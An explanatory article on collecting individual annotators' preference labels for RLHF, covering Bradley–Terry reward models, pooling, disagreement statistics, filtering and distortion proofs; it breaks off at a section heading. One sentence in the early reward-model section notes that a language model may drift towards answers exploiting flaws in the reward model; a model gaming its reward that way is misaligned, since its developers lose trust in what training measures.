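# Collecting preference labels from individual people: disagreement, cost and sparse data

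## What individual-level preference labels are and what they are for

A preference label records one person's judgement of which of two or more language model answers is the best reply to a prompt, or the score that person gives each answer. Developers collect large numbers of these labels to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually pool the labels, using them without regard to who gave each one. Individual-level data are the same labels stored with a non-identifying ID for the annotator, the person who gave them, so that researchers can look at one person's labels together. Most users of the finished model have never labelled anything.

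### From one label to a trained model

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) works through one record from this public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting training example is a triple of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

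Developers then use the triples to train a reward model, which scores answers. They commonly replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number, then adjust the model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since otherwise it may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists selecting training data and ranking candidate answers once a model is in service as uses for reward models. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the best known of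 them, direct preference optimisation, keeps the same assumption about how the labels arise.

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% probability that an annotator picks Ramaphosa. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is 0.20 for a Ramaphosa vote and 1.70 for a Zuma vote. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

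Labels come in other formats too. PRISM's annotators placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored a score from 1 to 100 that they never saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset for which people picked the best of four answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that scoring four answers puts them all in order, which gives six comparisons if there are no ties, while picking the best gives three and leaves the other answers unordered. Scores also show how strongly someone prefers an answer, but Kirk and colleagues concede that a slider takes more thought, adds noise and makes it harder to compare people, who may give different scores to an answer they like equally.

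### What the annotator's ID adds

Who does the labelling matters little for the South African question but a great deal for a prompt from Zhang and colleagues, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer suggests that the reader find strength in their faith, while the other is secular and says that healing takes time. Some people want the first and some the second, and neither group is mistaken.

If one annotator's scores favour the religious answer by 2 points, the formula gives an 88% chance that she will choose it. Another annotator's scores may favour the secular answer by the same margin. A pooled reward model fitted to equal numbers of labels from both will then settle on a difference of zero, as it would for two people who found the answers equally good. Including the annotator's ID in the record lets the score depend on the person as well as on the prompt and the answer, without changing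 the rest of the formula. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes the same dataset both ways, once with a user field in every record and once after a majority vote has removed it.

Recording which rater gave each label takes almost no extra work. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rater's ID is already available when the label is collected and need not reveal who the rater is. Getting enough labels from each rater is harder. A pooled model improves with every label, whoever gave it. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model of one person has to learn from that person's own short history, with whatever help it can get from other people's.

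The size of a preference dataset is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels each person gave. Twenty trained annotators could supply 100,000 labels by giving 5,000 each, and 5,000 people could supply the same number by giving 20 each. Training on pooled labels can use either dataset in the same way. The first has a lot of information about twenty people but none about anyone else. If the population splits 51 to 49 on some question, more than a third of randomly drawn panels of twenty will have a majority for the less popular answer, and collecting more labels from the same twenty people will not correct that. The second dataset covers the population far better, but 20 labels per person, mostly on different prompts, leave much uncertain about any one person's preferences.

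Real datasets differ by about this much. Zhang and colleagues compare theirs with PRISM and with HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Median per annotator | Labels kept apart by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | unknown (mean about 1,470) | no |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 | yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 | yes |

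HH has by far the most labels per annotator, but the released file does not show which annotator gave each label, so nobody outside the company can use the labels to study a single annotator.

### What pooling assumes

A Bradley–Terry model without a term for the individual annotator treats all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences. Barreto and colleagues compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences equal the population's average. *PEBS* (2026) adds that the average rater may not match any actual annotator.

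Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% the other. A developer who cannot tell users apart can either always serve the majority answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or serve each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A reward model that fits the split exactly will score the two answers only 0.04 apart, nearly a tie, but a system that always serves the highest-scoring candidate will still give everyone the majority answer.

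They then recast the problem as a game. In the pooled version, the player picks one of two answers before a random user arrives, and scores a point if that user prefers it. The best strategy is always to pick the majority answer, which wins 51% of rounds. In the other version, the user arrives before the player picks. If a given user prefers the first answer with probability z, the best strategy wins with probability max(z, 1 − z) for that user. The average of this over users is never below the 51% of the pooled game.

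The informed player's win rate can also equal 51%, so the case for individual-level data depends on when knowing the user raises it above that. If the population consists of two firm camps, a player who knows the user wins every round. If every person chooses the first answer at random 51% of the time, knowing the user doesn't help, even though the pooled data are the same. Between these extremes, people might each lean towards one answer and choose it four times in five, so the informed player wins 80% of rounds. The game also gives the player each user's true z, which a real system has to estimate from a few labels. With two firm camps, a system that guesses the user's camp correctly 60% of the time wins only 60% of rounds.

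### Serving, averaging and auditing

People collect individual-level data for three different purposes, and a dataset that is good for one may be poor for another.

Serving each user differently requires enough labels from each person to predict that person's next choice, with some held back to check the prediction. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, notes that few datasets have the features this task requires. Users must also disagree with one another for personalisation to help. Dong and colleagues measured how often the majority's label matched each user's own. For the five most active annotators in a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the match ranged from 81% to 87%. A perfect personal model could therefore gain at most 19 points for any of them, and less if part of the gap comes from the annotator's own inconsistency. In a simulated dataset, where eight reward models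 stand in for users, the match ranged from 33% to 93%, and a single shared model fails some of these simulated users badly. Personalisation also lowered performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20% in their tests.

Averaging preferences fairly over a population requires labels from a broad range of people. A few labels from each person are enough if the people resemble those the model will serve. Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing one language model for everybody by having panels of different make-up pick their favourite. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that served the population worse. Panels of 100 American men chose models that served the US sample as a whole worse than those chosen by panels of 100 drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that did at least as well on the overall average as those chosen by representative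 panels, but served non-white participants worse, which the average alone would not have shown. Even the best single model, shown beside three random others, would be chosen by a US participant at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Annotator IDs are useful even to someone who only wants an average. Pooled training gives every label equal weight, so an annotator with 500 labels counts for 25 times as much as one with 20. With IDs, an analyst can give each person equal weight instead. The analyst must also decide what to estimate, which Liu and colleagues regard as the central statistical difficulty. The target might be an average, a subgroup's preference, one person's preference, or a compromise that still works when people's preferences conflict. Voting methods work best with shared items, which are prompts with fixed answers that several annotators label. Community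 Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, while PRISM and HH have one annotator per prompt.

Auditing a dataset means finding out whose views it holds, and it requires no reward model. The auditor needs items that several annotators labelled, annotator IDs and, for questions about social groups, some facts about the annotators. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, audited three older collections of labels on emotion, sentiment and hate speech. They compared each annotator with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In the sentiment data, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference, while differences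 by gender and politics were not significant. Low agreement can also come from careless work, so a low kappa is a reason to look more closely at an annotator but doesn't by itself show that their views differ. If the publisher releases only percentages for each item, an auditor can see which items people dispute but not whether the same people dissent every time. Finding that out requires labels with annotator IDs.

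*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared how ordinary crowdworkers and subject experts judged the same answers from language models. The winning answer reversed between the two groups on 9.2% of items in the MultiPref dataset and 8.5% in MT-Bench, and the majority label changed on 23.6% and 30.5%, respectively. Some of this must be chance, since each group in MultiPref supplied only two labels per item. The ranking of the models under test was the same with either group's labels, so checking only the ranking would have missed these differences. They still matter for reward models, which train on the individual items.

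### How pooling became the normal practice

Pooling different people's labels is older than RLHF. Around 2010, language-processing researchers began buying labels from online crowdworkers. Individual judgements were unreliable, so several workers labelled each item and a majority vote produced the single "ground truth" label that standard training methods required. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that this assumes every item has one correct label, which the majority probably found. That assumption suits labelling parts of speech far better than detecting offence. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting crowdsourced labelling, describes majority voting as common practice but warns that it may exclude minority views. RLHF kept the single label per item but mostly dropped the vote. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, keeps only one of MultiPref's four labels per comparison to imitate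 typical collection. With one label per comparison, pooling only requires leaving out who gave each label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the usual record as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and according to Xu and colleagues, most reward models are still trained on pooled labels.

### The decisions a collector faces

The three purposes compete for the same labels. Depth calls for many from each person, breadth for many people, and auditing for many people on the same few items. Once a collector has decided which of these matters most, the remaining decisions come in roughly this order:

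1. How often people disagree on the chosen subject, and whether that reflects different preferences or mostly error.
2. How many labels each person must give before they predict that person better than a model of the whole population does.
3. Which prompts and answers to show, given that nobody can express a preference for a kind of answer that is not on offer.
4. Whom to recruit, at what price, and how to check their work.
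5. How to divide a fixed budget between more people, more items and second judgements of the same item by the same person.
6. How to fit a model when each person has given only a few labels.
7. How to test, on choices kept out of the fitting, whether the result reflects the person.

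## Measuring disagreement between annotators and finding its causes

To judge whether disagreement on a subject reflects different preferences or mostly error, a collector can measure how often annotators disagree on the kind of prompt they will see, then look at what they disagree about.

### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of shared items to which two annotators give the same label. It overstates how much they have in common, because two people choosing at random between two answers would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

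kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs of answers, each chooses answer A half the time, and they agree on 70 pairs. By chance they would both choose A on 25 pairs and both choose B on 25, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both had chosen A on 80 pairs, they would agree on 68 pairs by chance, and the same 70 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.06. Collectors who shuffle the order of the answers mostly avoid this problem, because annotators then choose A and B about equally often.

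Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one, so a weighted kappa isn't comparable with an unweighted one.

Two annotators who label 100 pairs can reach a kappa of 0.4 in very different ways. They might hold firm, opposite preferences on 30 pairs and make no mistakes. They might share every preference but each mislabel 18% of the pairs. They might also agree firmly on 40 pairs and choose at random on the other 60. Each case produces about 70 agreements, but only firm, opposite preferences give a personalised model anything to learn. Telling these cases apart requires repeat labels, in which the same person judges the same pair again,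 and people can be quite inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who judged comparisons again after three days preferred the same answer 68% of the time. An overall kappa also doesn't show which prompts people disagree on, since strong disagreement on a few prompts and mild doubt about all of them can give the same average.

### Agreement rates in preference datasets

Agreement on two-way choices between general-purpose answers has stayed near 70% for years. The earliest figures come from harder tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. Random picks would match 25% of the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47, compared with 0.40 for 70% agreement on a two-way choice. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers less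 often, on 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed on 72% of two-way comparisons. Agreement was much lower when the summaries were close. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports agreement of about 73% among about 40 contractors. Most comparisons in that study got only one label because of the cost.

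Counting ties changes agreement figures a good deal. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. On the first turn of each conversation, they agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. Excluding ties also raises chance agreement from 33% to 50%, so kappa goes from about 0.45 to 0.62. The 81% figure uses 479 votes instead of 721 because it omits the comparisons people found closest.

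Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered no tie option, to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look harder for differences. The drawback for individual-level data is that someone who is indifferent must still choose, and that choice looks like a preference in the record.

More recent agreement figures vary with the task. *HREF* (2024) measured agreement on how well answers follow instructions, and *RMB* (2024) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons covering general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers replies for dementia caregivers, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) the persuasiveness of arguments. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a comparison task with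 a fixed protocol, which the paper calls objectively decidable.

| Source | Annotators | Labels and ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HREF* | Native English speakers with degrees | Four per pair | 67.0%, from 59.5% to 74.3% by type of task |
| *RMB* | Students | Two-way comparisons | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI annotators | Three to five per pair, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering |
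| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions | Three to five per pair, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Human raters | Three per pair, three options | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | People who passed two attention checks | Two-way comparisons | 56.0%, alpha 0.118 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Three annotators | Three per pair, four options including two kinds of tie | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

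The last column mixes measures, so ranking its rows would mean little. Agreement on persuasiveness is barely above the 50% that coin tosses would give. The students in *RMB* agreed much more about which answer was harmless than about which was helpful. The HelpSteer3 figure covers only the labels left after the researchers removed outlying labels and items that divided annotators, so the 0.489 is a better guide to how much annotators agree without filtering.

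### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose publishers had previously released only merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Its 189 annotators, from the crowdwork platform Prolific, labelled about 225 pairs each. Four people judged each pair, rating one answer significantly or slightly better, or calling a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 annotators, who labelled 75 pairs each on average. Three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from these scores, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

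A pair counted as divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all gave only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The 39% can include labeling mistakes as well as differences in taste, so it doesn't measure how often tastes differ. If four people shared every preference but each independently mislabeled 10% of pairs, they would still split on 34% of pairs. Three such people would split on 27%, so adding annotators raises the percentage even when their preferences stay the same.

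To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 divergent examples from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Four of these concern style (length, format, taste and technical level) and another four concern refusals.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
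| Length | On whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer has 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two answers on regional hot pots, one a numbered list and the other under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, only one of which names the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
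| Safety | On physically disciplining a pet, one answer rejects the idea and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One answer declines to work out a garbled sum and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two answers push back differently on a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
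| Errors | An answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, for a different problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

One example can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests, which probably explains why disagreements about safety and refusal style appear there and not in HelpSteer2.

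Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, with factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt influencing over 75% of cases. Their evidence that disagreements have reasonable causes is stronger than their evidence that those causes are lasting. When three of them classified 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.59 and 0.58. Most pairs of answers also differ in length, so a reader can easily attribute a disagreement to length when it came from an annotator clicking in a hurry. Reading the examples cannot show whether the annotator who chose the 53-word answer would choose the shorter answer next time.

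### How pooled reward models treat divided items

Zhang and colleagues tested whether pooled reward models give two answers nearly equal scores when annotators are evenly divided between them. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and some on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. The gap between the two scores was about as large on divided pairs as on agreed ones. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged scores, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

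Merging the labels explains part of this, because votes of 4–0 and 3–1 are recorded identically. But training on every label didn't solve the problem, probably because a new pair has no votes, so the model has to rely on features that usually win, such as extra detail. A single score also can't represent that an answer is good for some people and bad for others.

The researchers therefore trained a model to predict both the mean and the variance of each answer's score. They measured how well it identified divided pairs using AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Standard Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. The mean-and-variance model reached 0.62 and 0.58, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences.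 A model that predicted the full spread of HelpSteer2's scores reached 0.65. Disagreement can therefore be predicted to some extent from the text alone, but the text doesn't show which user wants which answer.

Using a language model as the judge in testing has the same weakness. In the same study, such a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. A system that asks for clarification or follows a cautious refusal policy can therefore lose points on questions where people disagree about what it should do.

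### Groups, items and individuals

Average preferences differ between demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how groups ranked language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. If people of the same age, sex or politics also wanted the same answers as each other, a collector could ask each user a few questions about themselves instead of asking for dozens of labels.

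Small differences between groups can reorder a ranking. If 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer one model to another, the order flips between the groups, but guessing a person's choice from their age will be right only 55% of the time. Treating a group's average as a description of its members is called the ecological fallacy.

Ratings differ between demographic groups, but they also vary widely within them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Sex alone does not determine these judgements, however, since Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 within each sex. It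 ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups. The paper also reports that ratings differed on 85.3% of items, but this figure is high partly because it counts a 4 against a 5 as disagreement. Three people picking at random from five options would differ 96% of the time.

The size of the group differences depends on the statistical model. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) collected offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments from 262 people, on a five-point scale, in a dataset called POPQUORN. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, while women's and men's ratings differed by a statistically insignificant 0.02. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the data with a term for each annotator, which allows for some people being stricter than others. No demographic characteristic then had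 a clear effect of its own. Without that term, the model counts the roughly 50 ratings from one strict annotator as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so the result doesn't prove that demographics have no influence.

The content of the comments mattered more. Of the seven effects that remained clear in POPQUORN, five were linguistic features, such as the number of hateful words. In a second dataset, on hate speech, 11 of 15 were. These features explain why one comment gets a higher rating than another, not why two people disagree about the same comment. The other two POPQUORN effects are more relevant to disagreement because they combine a feature of the comment with a characteristic of the annotator. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Maurer and colleagues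 also found that the patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a developer can't safely assume that a group difference found on one subject will hold on another.

A more direct test is whether demographic information helps predict one person's labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added components for social groups to models that already predicted individual annotators' toxicity labels. This did not significantly improve performance, which suggests that group membership adds little once a model has a person's own labels.

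Individual annotators also have their own habits in explaining their labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tested for these habits by shuffling the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times, which keeps the explanations but breaks any link between one person's explanations across items. In one dataset, 15 of 20 features of the explanations varied more between real annotators than between shuffled ones, and in another, 18 of 20 did. Most of these differences were small, and a consistent way of explaining labels does not necessarily mean a consistent preference between answers.

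None of these studies reports what percentage of the variation in preference labels comes from the group, the item and the person. Survey research gives a rough idea of how little a group label can explain. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that in the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. When language models simulated the respondents, these figures rose to 60–69% for gender roles and up to 67% for banks. Simulating users from their demographics would therefore make members of a group look far more alike than they are.

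Group membership can help check whether a dataset covers the population, and it may offer a weak first guess about a new user, but it can't replace labels from that user. Even a good record of the person will leave some variation unexplained, because the same user may want different answers when browsing casually and when making a critical decision, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out.

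### When disagreement is error

Many developers treat disagreement as a flaw to remove. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators matched domain experts only about 70% of the time, and they list disagreement among the causes of unreliable reward models. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the usual remedies to raise agreement on helpfulness, which started at a weighted kappa of 0.465. They clarified the guidelines, had their vendor remove annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the three most similar labels for each item. Kappa rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped items whose scores still differed by more than two points. In all, they and the vendor excluded about half of the annotations.

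Some of that gain comes from the selection itself. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always agree, so keeping three matching labels produces unanimity from random choices. The effect is less extreme on HelpSteer2's graded scale, but we still can't tell from the rise in kappa how much the guidelines helped.

Filtering also removes real disagreement. HelpSteer2-Preference uses a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which answer the annotator preferred. A pair with labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 first loses the −3, then is dropped from the dataset because the other three labels are still too far apart. HelpSteer2-Preference also leaves out the 22% of samples whose average label rounded to zero. These steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 but removed many of the comparisons that would have been most informative about individuals.

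Filtering can be worthwhile for an ordinary reward model. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs, and 73.9% after training on the much larger HH dataset. RewardBench designates one better answer for each prompt. HelpSteer2 also had answers from newer models and scores on several qualities, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Agreement among the summarisation researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other, which suggests that annotators miss things, though some of the researchers may simply have given way.

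Keeping annotators' disagreements in the training data can help even when a developer wants one model for everybody. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on toxicity ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Keeping every rating may also have given the models more examples to learn from, so the gain may not come entirely from preserving minority views.

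Whether disagreement reflects error or real differences in preference depends on what people are comparing. If one answer is demonstrably correct, as in arithmetic, working code or questions of fact, a dissenting label is usually a mistake, and better guidelines or more expert annotators will improve the data. For length, format, technical level and literary taste, guidelines can also raise agreement, but they do so by replacing the annotators' preferences with those of whoever wrote the guidelines. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its researchers were partly training the model on their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered the labellers' questions.

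Disagreement over unclear prompts and refusals doesn't fully fit either view. Two annotators who read a prompt differently may have identical tastes, and a clarifying question to the user would resolve their disagreement. A developer may want one refusal policy for everyone, in which case disagreement is useful for choosing the policy but not for personalising it.

The same distinction applies to judging annotators. An annotator who is regularly in the minority on factual questions is probably careless or doesn't know the subject well enough, while one who is in the minority only on length and format may just like short, plain answers. A filter based on overall agreement, like the one HelpSteer2's vendor used, can remove both kinds of annotator.

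## How many labels each person must give

A developer who wants one model for everybody could ask each person for a single label and spend the rest of the budget on recruiting more people. With enough people, these labels show which of two answers wins more votes. But even with many voters, they don't always show which answer is better for people on average, because a vote doesn't record how strongly the voter prefers one answer.

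### How a pooled vote can pick the worse answer

Let a person's utility for an answer, meaning how much they value it, be their score for it in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose 60% of people score answer A 2 points above answer B, and 40% score B 4 points above A. B has the higher average utility, because the average difference in A's favour is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But A's supporters choose A 88.1% of the time and B's supporters choose A 1.8% of the time, so A wins 53.6% of comparisons. A pooled reward model fitted to those votes would score A 0.14 higher than B.

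This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Increasing the utility gap from 0 to 2 units raises the chance of choosing the favourite from 50% to 88%, but increasing it from 2 to 4 adds only another 10 points. B's supporters care twice as much as A's, but their votes are only slightly more predictable. If every unit added 12.5 points instead, gaps of 2 and 4 would give 75% and 100%, so A would win 45% of comparisons and the vote would match the average utility.

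*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three summaries of different lengths. Everyone values the medium summary at 1. A third of people value the long one at 4 and the short one at 0, another third value the short one at 4 and the long one at 0, and the rest value both at 0. The long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, but the medium one wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of them. Pooled training therefore favours the medium summary, even though nobody feels strongly about it.

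The pooled ranking can also change with how often each answer appears in the comparisons, even though this doesn't affect average utility. Using estimates from 1,519 Pew survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each answer appeared could reorder the pooled ranking for 306 questions and change the top answer for 136.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

A could also win 53.6% of comparisons if everyone favoured it by 0.14 units. With one anonymous label per person, this population would produce the same data as the one with two camps, so no analysis could tell them apart. Adding more people would only make the estimate of 53.6% more precise.

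Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much utility can be lost this way. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Their proof uses a population much like this one: about 19% of people value one particular answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. If people choose an answer they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99% of comparisons, the two groups' votes cancel out and every pair of answers splits about 50–50. The minority's answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the votes don't reveal which answer it is, so a method can do no better than pick at random.

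When there are many answers and each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where utilities run from 0 to 1 and β sets how closely choices follow them. At β = 4.6, which corresponds to the 99% in the example, the limit is about 2.34. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that hold up in votes against any alternative, reaches this limit exactly. Ordinary RLHF does worse, with a worst case of at least about β when β is large, or twice the limit.

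Collecting two or more labels per person weakens this result but doesn't remove it. An elaborate method might use the connections between one person's choices to find the minority's answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that almost never chooses an answer that loses every head-to-head vote. B is such an answer in the two-camp example, so extra labels won't help a developer choose B unless the developer is also willing to overrule the majority.

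Shirali and colleagues prove a similar impossibility without using the Bradley–Terry formula. If the population contains at least two types of people and choice probabilities change smoothly with utility, no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels. They also show that standard estimation methods can't recover the variance of people's preferences from such labels, which rules out even an approximate correction.

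### Two labels from the same person

Asking each person to compare A and B twice would distinguish a population where everyone favours A by 0.14 from one split into two firm camps. A person's two answers would match about 50% of the time in the first population and 86% in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that repeat labels can also show how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

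Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. Their correction has three steps:

1. They train a model on pairs of labels from the same person to predict how often that person's two choices go together. The labels can be on different prompts.
2. They apply this model to a comparison paired with itself. This gives the share of people who would choose A both times, and subtracting the square of A's overall share gives the variance of people's choice probabilities.
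3. They divide by the squared slope of the logistic curve to get the variance of the utility gaps, then use it to adjust the win probabilities that DPO predicts.

In the two-camp example, 46.6% of people would choose A twice, so the variance of the choice probabilities is 0.466 − 0.536² = 0.179. Even with the correct average gap of −0.4, step 3 converts this to a variance of about 3.1 for the utility gaps, but the true variance is 8.6. The method treats the curve as nearly straight around the average, which works poorly when preferences are this strong. If the data contain no repeats, step 2 also relies on the model to extrapolate from different prompts.

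In a small simulation with three types of people, the correction brought DPO closer to the policy that maximised average utility. Ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the same two groups of answers as that policy. Making the correction stronger than the theoretically recommended strength improved the result further.

But two labels per person can't always show which option has the higher average utility, even with unlimited people. Suppose half the population favours A by 3.14 units and the other half favours B by 2.06. As in the original example, A wins 53.6% of comparisons and repeat labels match 86% of the time, but this time A has the higher average utility, by 0.54 units.

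### A label from every type of person

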